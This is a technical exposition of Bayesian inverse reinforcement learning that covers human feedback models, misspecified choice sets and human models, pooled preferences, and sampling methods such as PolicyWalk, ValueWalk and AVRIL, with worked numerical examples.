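| Feedback | Options the person could choose | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
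| Shutdown | Switch off, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

In this model, switching a robot off is evidence that stopping is better than whatever the robot was about to do, and the robot can apply that evidence to later tasks. If the person watches and does nothing, that is evidence for the robot's plan under the same formula.

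To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed. The relative sizes of the coefficients matter as much as their level, because a few clumsy pushes can outweigh careful comparisons if a designer gives hurried pushes the same β.

A comparison has an explicit set of options, but for most other feedback the learner has to guess what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet nearby that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices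 and fewer peanuts.

They tested this kind of error in simulation on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in one randomly generated set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. The robot then acted on its posterior mean reward. Regret measures how much worse this robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so regret can be negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

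| Who had the best option | Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set | Larger | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set | Partly overlapping | No clear direction | 2.059 |

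The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases the person's best available demonstration was the worst one in the robot's assumed set. For example, the person could offer only long routes through lava and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter and safer routes had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted both lava and a long trip.

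Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake on a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end of the route, while the robot's model also allowed other routes. This one difference produced a regret of 0.666 and an underconfident posterior.

Their results suggest erring towards a larger set of options, because this makes the dangerous overlap less likely. A larger set takes more computation, since the denominator of the likelihood sums over every option. The evidence is limited to small grids, simulated people and mostly random option sets.

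### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner that assumes nothing about how people err can't separate a person's reward from their irrationality by observing behaviour, even if it prefers simple explanations.

They give the learner every advantage in data by assuming that it already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state. It then looks for a planner p, a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. Several absurd pairs reproduce the policy perfectly:

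- The person wants nothing. The planner ignores its input and always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person does the worst they can. Both the reward and the planner from the previous pair change sign, so the person picks the lowest reward at every step.

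If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does −R paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of its input. In a Boltzmann model of single choices, this amounts to allowing a negative β. For example, a traveller whose reward is 2 higher for the motorway than for the other route, with a β of 1, makes the same choices as one whose reward is 2 lower, with a β of −1.

A prior that favours simple pairs does not rule the absurd ones out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute π from it and then build each absurd pair with a few extra instructions, so the descriptions of the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible. The description of a sensible pair has to include the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate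 than when they price wine. All the pairs predict the behaviour equally well, so the data never change their relative probabilities. If each extra bit of program halves the prior, a sensible pair that needs 100 more bits than an absurd one stays 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result about the absurd pairs, assuming a programming language that can express basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible pairs need longer programs, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. They also find that measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs don't remove the problem. Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove it either, although this can resolve some ambiguities about a rational person's reward.

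They argue that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the reversed traveller.

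Another reply is to use other kinds of data. The learner could ask people what they want, but answering a question is also behaviour, so it must still assume that people mostly tell the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss looking inside the decision process instead. They imagine Alice, a poker player who calls a bet. One version of her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other wants to flatter her opponent by losing, so she estimates her chance from his confidence and calls if it is below one half. Both take the same action for opposite rewards, but the steps of the calculation reveal which Alice is playing. To do this with a real person, someone would first have to establish what each step in the brain represents, which requires further assumptions.

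*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Designers therefore have to assume something about people, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong.

### How much error a human model can contain

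*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effect of irrational behaviour with the effect of misreading it. When the learner knew the type and degree of a simulated person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes hurt inference and sometimes helped. When the learner instead assumed that every person was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, the harm to inference was much larger than those differences. In one grid example, a person who planned at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward without considering a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

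Hong and colleagues ask whether a small error in the human model always leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measure error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Their analysis concerns the best-fitting reward parameters and doesn't cover the width of a posterior.

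Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a true human policy that is arbitrarily close to the model yet produces a squared error more than half the maximum. This policy differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. In their example, when the reward parameter is below 0.001, the person becomes a billion times more likely to choose within a small window around the observed action. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the learner sampled, and Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice.

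Their positive result is

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average runs over the states the person actually visits. The bound requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. They also assume that a single reward fits best, which sets aside the ambiguities that data can't resolve.

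The bound can be very loose. For a person who undervalues the future, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence by

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̃ − γ∗| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ∗)),

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ∗ is the person's own. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 80. A divergence of 80 would mean that the model gives the person's typical actions a probability around e⁸⁰ times too small, so the limit excludes almost nothing.

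The practical case rests more on their experiments. In three grid mazes, simulated people either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or undervalued the future. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, other simulated people misjudged the engine or had not finished learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate these players and moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The reward error shrank as the model improved. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad.

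*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion because it requires a guarantee that holds for every reward function. It measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred and true rewards rank all policies identically. It proves that the Boltzmann model tolerates a mistake only if the real person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward, and many realistic mistakes don't have this form.

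Their theorem on the discount factor applies to the myopic people in Hong and colleagues' mazes. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the learner has no guarantee of an error below 0.5, a distance at which the learned and true reward functions are nearly orthogonal. This is because a learner that assumes a γ of 0.95 can't detect potential shaping that uses 0.95. If the true value is 0.94, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains after every step. A potential of 1,000 in one state then acts as a spurious reward of 10 for each visit.

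The same happens when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. Rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 for two next states cancel out if the learner thinks the states are equally likely. But if the true odds are 51 to 49, the rewards average +20.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. When β is 1, a traveller who prefers the motorway by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the coast road by the same amount takes the motorway 49.75% of the time. Their policies are almost the same although their preferences are opposite. Confusing the two would do little harm, because neither traveller cares much which road they take, but it is the largest possible error under a distance between rewards that ignores scale.

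The Boltzmann model is, however, robust to a wrong β when data is unlimited. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mainly describes what a learner converges to with infinite data. In that limit, a wrong β only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The toll example is different because it has only ten choices, and because the tolls fix the reward's scale, so the learner can't absorb a wrong β by rescaling.

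The two groups disagree less than it appears from their conclusions. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits best, while Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and the environment depend on the freedom to add potentials or to move reward between possible next states. A neural network that can assign any reward to any transition has a great deal of this freedom, while a learner that infers a few feature weights has little. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. For a Bayesian learner, a prior that makes huge potentials improbable would have a similar effect. A richer hypothesis space is less likely to leave out the true reward, but it makes the posterior more sensitive to errors in the human model.

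### When the data come from many people

Language model developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward function to all of them. Suppose half of the travellers in a dataset prefer the motorway by 2 and the other half prefer the coast road by 2, so the pooled choices split evenly. After 1,000 choices, a learner that assumes one shared reward puts 90% of its posterior on a difference between −0.10 and +0.10. This is close to indifference, even though every traveller prefers one road by 2.

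Pooling can also favour the wrong option. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1, and 30% prefer answer B by 10. Answer A wins about 51% of comparisons, so a single fitted reward ranks it first, although B is better by 2.3 on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that ordinary preference learning implicitly ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the others. Their alternative gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that the verdict depends on something the learner can't see, such as who was judging or which goal they had in mind.

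This spread is different from uncertainty about one person's intent, which that person's own choices can reduce. In the traveller example, the standard deviation across the population stays at 2 however many people the learner observes. For a new traveller, the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each preference. If that traveller takes the motorway once, the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.88, and if they take it again, it rises to 0.98.

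An assistant that mistakes variation across the population for uncertainty about its user will keep asking questions the user has already answered. If it instead treats a narrow posterior over the shared reward as knowledge of its user, it will act confidently on a preference the user may not have.

Other methods infer an individual user's reward directly. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network that turns a few of a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden vector. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input, so the distribution expresses uncertainty about that user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users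 share, which leaves only a short list of weights to infer for a new user. *Agentic-Priors* also models individual users, using a language model to propose a prior over one user's weights.

These methods need to know which answers came from the same person. If travellers split evenly between two roads, the data fit equally well whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer each road, and only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish the two cases. Even a perfect posterior for every individual doesn't determine what a system that serves all of them should do. Jeon and colleagues describe how to aggregate preferences ethically as an open problem, and Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn.

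## Sampling the posterior when every candidate requires planning

The candidates, the prior and the model of the human determine the posterior through Bayes' rule, but computing it can be infeasible. If each of 144 states can have one of ten reward levels, there are 10¹⁴⁴ candidates, and no computer can score them all and sum the scores to get P(D). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this sum by moving at random from one candidate to the next, following a rule that makes the time it spends at each candidate proportional to that candidate's posterior probability. The visited candidates are samples from the posterior. If 30% of them penalise grass, the probability that the person dislikes grass is about 0.3.

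### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir call their version of this walk PolicyWalk. Each candidate assigns every state a reward from a grid with spacing δ.

1. Pick a random candidate r and solve its planning problem.
2. Propose a neighbour r′ by choosing one state at random and raising or lowering its reward by δ.
3. Find the optimal action values under r′.
4. Use them to compute the likelihood of the demonstrations, and multiply it by the prior probability of r′.
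5. Move to r′ with the acceptance probability below. Otherwise stay at r and count it again.
6. Go back to step 2.

acceptance probability = min(1, P(D | r′) P(r′) / (P(D | r) P(r)))

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule for proposals that are equally likely in both directions. For example, if two neighbours have posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the walk accepts every proposed move to the more probable one and half of those to the less probable one. When the walk visits them in proportion to these probabilities, it moves equally often in each direction (0.1 × 1 = 0.2 × 0.5), so the proportions stay the same.

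In the junction example, suppose the learner knows everything except the reward for reaching the wide gap, and has seen the driver brake five times. With β = 1, δ = 0.5 and a flat prior, the driver brakes with probability 0.690 if the gap is worth 3. If it is worth 2.5, the Q-value of braking falls from 1.7 to 1.25 and the probability falls to 0.587. A walk at 3 therefore accepts a proposed move to 2.5 with probability (0.587/0.690)⁵, or about 0.44. It always accepts a move to 3.5, because the observed braking is more likely at that value.

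Step 3 takes most of the computation, and PolicyWalk saves some of it by keeping the best policy for the current candidate. Because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, the algorithm can quickly compute the old policy's value under r′ and check whether any other action now does better. If none does, the old policy is still optimal and PolicyWalk needs no further planning. In the junction example, the old policy stays optimal as long as the gap is worth more than about 2.1. If some action does better, PolicyWalk runs policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. It starts from the old policy, which usually needs only a few changes.

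P(D) is the same for both candidates, so it cancels in the acceptance ratio. The sum over actions in the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward, so it doesn't cancel, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant in their analysis. Without that sum, adding 0.1 to every state's reward would raise every Q-value by 1 when γ is 0.9. The score for five observed actions would rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, although the driver's choices would be no different. Bajgar and colleagues include the sum in their likelihood.

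### How long the walk takes in theory

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof assumes at most N observed actions and a uniform prior on rewards between −R_max and R_max, with R_max shrinking in proportion to 1/N.

The conditions on the rewards keep the posterior close to a single smooth hill, which a random walk can explore quickly. But the bound also contains the factor

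exp(4βN R_max / (1 − γ)).

With R_max = 1/N, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem describes how the number of steps grows with the number of states, but the number of steps may still be too large to be practical.

Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on R_max is hardly a restriction, since multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the best policy. However, small rewards also change the model of the human. With 144 states and R_max = 1/144, all Q-values lie between −0.07 and 0.07, so with β = 1 no action can be more than about 1.15 times as likely as another, and the learner would be assuming that the person acts almost at random. Raising β by a factor of 144 would correct this, but the exponent would then grow with N, making the bound on the number of steps exponential.

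The experiments are more encouraging. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk's reward estimates and policies were substantially better than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself on a problem with 16 states. They plotted sampled rewards for two of the states beside the rewards that had produced the same behaviour, and judged the two sets very close.

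### Two factors in the cost

The cost of one independent sample is the cost of scoring a proposal multiplied by the number of proposals between independent samples.

Suppose a grid has 144 states with 4 actions each, and each action can lead to 4 next states. Value iteration, a standard planning method, updates every action value in repeated sweeps until the values settle. With 200 sweeps, one proposal takes 144 × 4 × 4 × 200 = 460,800 operations, and 100,000 proposals take about 4.6 × 10¹⁰. A processor that performs a billion operations per second finishes in 46 seconds. Starting from the previous solution would reduce the number of sweeps.

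Not all of these proposals yield useful samples. The early ones reflect the random starting point, so the learner discards them as burn-in. The rest are correlated, because each candidate differs from the one before it in at most one reward. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would estimate a posterior mean equally well:

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

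where n is the number of samples kept and ρ_k is the correlation between samples k steps apart. If ρ_k is 0.99ᵏ, the denominator is 199. After a burn-in of 10,000, the remaining 90,000 samples are then worth about 450 independent ones.

The table applies the same 199 proposals per independent sample to harder problems. The middle row has six variables with 12 values each, and the last assumes that scoring a candidate takes five hours of reinforcement learning.

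| Problem | One proposal | One independent sample | 100,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 states | 0.0005 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 3 million states | 10 seconds | 32 minutes | 11 days |
| Five hours of reinforcement learning | 5 hours | 41 days | 57 years |

Running separate walks on a thousand computers would not shorten the burn-in, because every walk needs its own. At five hours per proposal, a burn-in of 10,000 proposals takes 5.7 years however many machines there are.

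The figure of 199 is also optimistic when every state has its own reward. Bajgar and colleagues explain that random-walk methods reject most large jumps, while small jumps produce tightly correlated samples. Suppose the data allow one state's reward to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and δ is 0.05. Crossing that range takes 40 steps in a straight line, but a random walk needs about 40², or 1,600. PolicyWalk picks this state once in every 144 proposals, so the crossing takes about 230,000 proposals, more than the whole run. With δ = 0.5 it would take about 2,300. But if the demonstrations fix another state's reward to within 0.1, the walk would reject almost every jump of that size in that state's reward.

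A small set of samples can miss a serious risk. If lava is deadly under candidates with a total posterior probability of 1%, a set of 50 independent samples will miss all of them 61% of the time. A set of 500 will miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

### Sampling only near the demonstrations

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, try to reduce the number of proposals. They observe that demonstrations often cover a small part of a large environment, and that inferring rewards everywhere else wastes computation. Their method scores each state's relevance by its similarity to the states the expert visited, and proposes reward changes more often for states with higher scores. States with very low scores keep their starting reward, which is the most probable value under the prior.

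The method's second change is a cooling schedule, which raises the ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that grows over time. This makes the walk increasingly unlikely to move to less probable candidates. Neither change reduces the computation needed for each proposal, because the algorithm still solves the whole planning problem every time.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini's 2013 thesis) tests the method on a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms. The expert gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps, acting at random 5% of the time. The error measure was the number of the expert's 5,000 actions that disagreed with the best policy for the current reward sample. Even with the true reward, roughly 190 actions would disagree because of the expert's random moves.

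| Method | Speed of convergence | Final disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | About 600 proposals | About 500 |
| PolicyWalk with cooling | About 3 times faster | About 500 |
| Cooling and relevance scores | About 10 times faster | About half as many |

A narrow definition of similarity, which covered little beyond the visited states, converged faster than a wider one but ended with more disagreements.

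These results measure how quickly the walk finds a good reward function, not how well it represents the posterior. With 225 states, 600 proposals change each state's reward fewer than three times on average. The cooling schedule started by raising the probability ratio to the power of 25. PolicyWalk would accept a proposal half as probable as the current candidate 50% of the time, but at that power the chance is about 1 in 34 million, so the algorithm is close to a search for the most probable reward function. Both versions with relevance scores also used cooling, so the experiment doesn't show what the scores would achieve on their own.

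The method also loses information about uncertainty. Michini notes that in ordinary PolicyWalk, rewards far from the demonstrations tend to "wander", because changing them barely affects the likelihood and the walk accepts almost every proposal. The wandering slows the estimate of the mean, but it correctly represents uncertainty, since the posterior for a room without evidence should be as wide as the prior. If the algorithm holds those rewards at zero, the samples show no uncertainty about rooms that nobody has demonstrated, and a robot sent into one would have no reason to be careful.

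### Reusing a fixed set of planning solutions

Another way to reduce computation is to do all the planning before sampling begins. In the same thesis, Michini splits the demonstrations into groups and explains each group by a single subgoal, with a positive reward at one state and zero elsewhere. If every subgoal is a state that the demonstrator visited, the algorithm can solve one planning problem per visited state and reuse the answers throughout. The number of planning problems then depends on the size of the dataset and not on how long sampling runs. The restriction is severe, however, because a list of subgoals can't express how much the person dislikes grass compared with a longer trip.

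Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep general reward functions and approximate the likelihood instead. Their method needs a training set of m state-action pairs (s_j, a_j), each from an agent that was optimising a known reward function r_j. It then estimates how likely an expert with reward r would be to produce the pair (s, a):

estimated P(s, a | r) = Σ K(distance from (s, a) to (s_j, a_j)) × K′(distance from r to r_j) / Σ K′(distance from r to r_j),

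where both sums run over the training set. The kernels K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that give nearby items more weight. In effect, the learner predicts what a person with reward r would do by averaging the behaviour of agents with similar rewards. No Q-values appear in the formula, so scoring a proposal needs no planning.

On a 4 × 4 grid, Mandyam and colleagues compared methods by how many times each had to run reinforcement learning. The original Bayesian algorithm needed several thousand runs to converge. With far fewer runs, the kernel method's reward samples led to better policies, although Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because the original algorithm had made too few proposals.

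The revised version of *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the training set as data that may already exist, such as records from clinicians whose notes state their treatment goals. It tests the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where a neural network compresses 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With four training rewards and fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, the method's errors were lower than or comparable to AVRIL's, a faster method that approximates the posterior with a simple distribution.

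Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true one does, but only if the training rewards cover the space of candidates and both the demonstrations and the training set grow without limit. Covering that space soon becomes impossible as the number of reward parameters grows. Using three values for each of 3 feature weights takes 27 training rewards, while using three values for each of 25 states takes about 850 billion. Each training reward requires its own planning solution or an existing expert.

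A small training set also limits what can be learned from the demonstrations. With the Gaussian kernel and Euclidean distance that Mandyam and colleagues use, the estimated likelihood from G training rewards can distinguish candidates along at most G − 1 directions. For example, if there are two training rewards, one favouring state A and the other state B, the estimated likelihood depends only on the difference between a candidate's rewards for A and B. The candidate's reward for state C has no effect, so the posterior for C is the same as the prior. In their 5 × 5 grid, with 25 unknown rewards and three training rewards, the posterior mean still pointed to the correct corner but was wrong in some other states.

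ValueWalk, a method from Bajgar and colleagues, samples action values first and derives the rewards from them, which avoids both repeated planning and a fixed training set.

### What more samples can repair

Running the walk longer reduces only sampling error, the difference between an average over the samples and the exact posterior average. The typical size of this error is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so halving it takes four times as many proposals.

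In the toll example, a learner that set β five times too high had a posterior for the traveller's willingness to pay with a mean of £7.50 and a standard deviation of about £0.60, while the true value was £6. The estimated mean would typically be within about £0.06 of £7.50 with 100 independent samples, and within about £0.006 with 10,000. Both estimates would still be about £1.50 too high, because the likelihood is wrong.

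A prior can cause the same kind of error. Ramachandran and Amir tested different priors on adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon. A prior that linked the rewards of similar states gave significantly more accurate rewards than priors that treated every state separately. A longer walk under one of those other priors would only have given a more precise estimate of a less accurate posterior.

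## Inferring action values first to avoid repeated planning

PolicyWalk proposes a reward function and then has to plan, because the likelihood depends on the optimal action values. Three later methods instead start with the action values and calculate the reward function that would produce them, which needs no planning.

The calculation uses the Bellman equation from the first section, rearranged:

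r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ × the expected value, over the next state s′, of the largest Q∗(s′, a′).

Given only the rewards, a planner has to solve this equation for the action values of all states and actions at once, because each value depends on later ones. If a learner already has the action values, it can substitute them directly into the right-hand side.

Suppose a car is in a slow or a fast lane, and at each step the driver stays in that lane or switches. Moving to the fast lane earns a reward of −1, each step of staying there earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

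| Lane and action | Reward | Optimal action value | Reward recovered from the action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, keep | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 |
| Slow, change | −1 | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| Fast, keep | 1 | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Fast, change | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 |

Starting from zero, value iteration takes 66 sweeps to bring all four action values within 0.01 of the correct ones. With γ = 0.99, it takes 917. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the general rule that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Recovering the rewards takes one subtraction per row, whatever γ is.

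In a discounted problem, every table of action values corresponds to exactly one expected reward function, so a learner can propose any table without checking that a matching reward function exists. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar one-to-one correspondence for a fixed policy when agents get a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Its method learns a single best-fitting set of action values. To recover rewards from action values, a learner still has to know or estimate where each action leads, because the calculation averages over next states.

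### Sampling action values

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a random walk over tables of action values. For each proposed table, the algorithm calculates the rewards, the prior at those rewards, and the likelihood from the action values. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the unnormalised posterior, which is all the acceptance rule needs.

The prior requires a correction. It is a probability density over rewards, and the step from action values to rewards stretches some regions and shrinks others. The density over action values is therefore

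p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) × det(I − γP̄),

where p_R is the prior over rewards and I is the identity matrix. P̄ contains the probability of going from each state-action pair to each next pair, if the agent takes the best action in the next state. The product (I − γP̄)Q is the Bellman calculation above in matrix form, and the determinant measures how much that calculation changes volumes.

In the lane example, the determinant is 0.1 for rewards that make it best to reach the fast lane and stay there, and 0.01 for rewards that make it best to stay in the current lane. Without the correction, the walk would give the rewards for staying in the current lane ten times too much weight relative to the others. But Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, probably because the determinant changes only when the best policy does. If the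 demonstrations already settle most of the policy, the determinant is nearly the same for all plausible candidates and cancels in the acceptance ratio.

ValueWalk also makes better proposals than PolicyWalk, which picks a neighbouring candidate at random. ValueWalk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current candidate as a ball on a surface whose low points are the most probable candidates. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path using the slope of the surface, and proposes the point where it ends up. That point can be far away and still probable, so successive samples are less correlated. The slope is easy to compute because ValueWalk replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation, and the other steps are already smooth.

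To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk the Hamiltonian sampler. They measured the seconds each method needed per effective sample:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. Hamiltonian sampling accounts for about a 13-fold speedup, and working with action values accounts for a further 24-fold speedup. On the nine-state grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the reward samples from the two methods.

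Larger problems require approximations. When the state is continuous, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs action values, and it evaluates the prior only at a chosen set of state-action pairs. This version leaves out the determinant. If the learner has only recorded transitions, ValueWalk also replaces the average over next states with the one next state observed in each transition.

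Calculating the reward from a single observed next state gives the right value on average, but Kang shows that squaring the result introduces a bias. Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. Its action value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the calculated reward is either −4.5 or +4.5. These average to the true reward of 0, but a Gaussian prior depends on the squared reward, which averages 20.25. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, the correct action values would look very improbable because of randomness in the environment. The bias disappears when each action has only one possible outcome.

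On three simulated control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed pendulum and landing a spacecraft), ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, mostly on a graphics processor, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to come close to expert performance, although both methods did so with 15. Once trained, ValueWalk chose each action in less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the computation happens during training.

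In the nine-state grid, the expert always headed for a corner where the task ended. This could mean that the corner was rewarding, or that every other square was unpleasant and the expert wanted to leave. ValueWalk's samples included both explanations and captured the correlation between the rewards, since the corner's reward was negative only in samples where other rewards were negative too. A method that gave each square's reward an independent normal distribution would miss this correlation.

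### One set of action values for many rewards

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid sampling altogether. They use variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior by optimisation. The standard way to do this is to maximise

average of log P(D | r) over q − KL(q, prior),

where q is the simple distribution over rewards and KL is the divergence that measured errors in the human model earlier. The first term favours rewards that explain the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

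Computing the first term requires solving the planning problem again for every reward function drawn from q. Chan and van der Schaar note that training a deep network to find the action values can take hours and would have to happen thousands of times. The optimisation would also require calculating how the result of each training run changes with the reward.

Their method, AVRIL (short for Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), trains two networks together instead. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and the other outputs a single set of action values Q. They maximise the sum, over the observed steps, of

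log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(r(s, a)), prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the demonstration. The first term fits the action values to the person's choices using the Boltzmann formula. The third calculates the reward implied by those action values and favours reward distributions that give it a high probability. The coefficient λ sets how closely the two networks have to agree. There is only one optimisation, so Chan and van der Schaar estimate that AVRIL is faster than MCMC by a factor of roughly the number of samples MCMC would need.

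In a test on records of intensive-care patients, AVRIL predicted whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator and whether they also gave antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared. Its inferred reward for ventilation also rose when a patient's blood oxygen fell, as one would expect. But the doctors' true reward function is unknown, so these results give little evidence of whether AVRIL's stated uncertainty was right.

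Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that one set of action values cannot reflect a whole distribution over rewards. In the lane example, adding 10 to every reward raises every action value by 100 but doesn't change the predicted driving. A true posterior would include both versions, weighted by the prior. AVRIL's second network can output only one set of action values, and the third term then pulls the reward distribution towards rewards that match that set.

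The objective also shows what determines the width of AVRIL's posterior. The variance σ² of the reward doesn't appear in the first term, which is the only one that measures how well the data fit. Take a single step with a standard normal prior and an implied reward of 0, which is also the mean of q. The terms that contain σ² are then

½(1 − λ) log σ² − ½σ²,

and their sum is largest when σ² = 1 − λ. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this result. With a λ of 0.1, the variance is 0.9, barely below the prior's. When λ reaches 1, it collapses to zero. If several actions share one reward, so that the third term counts it several times and the prior term only once, the collapse comes at a smaller λ.

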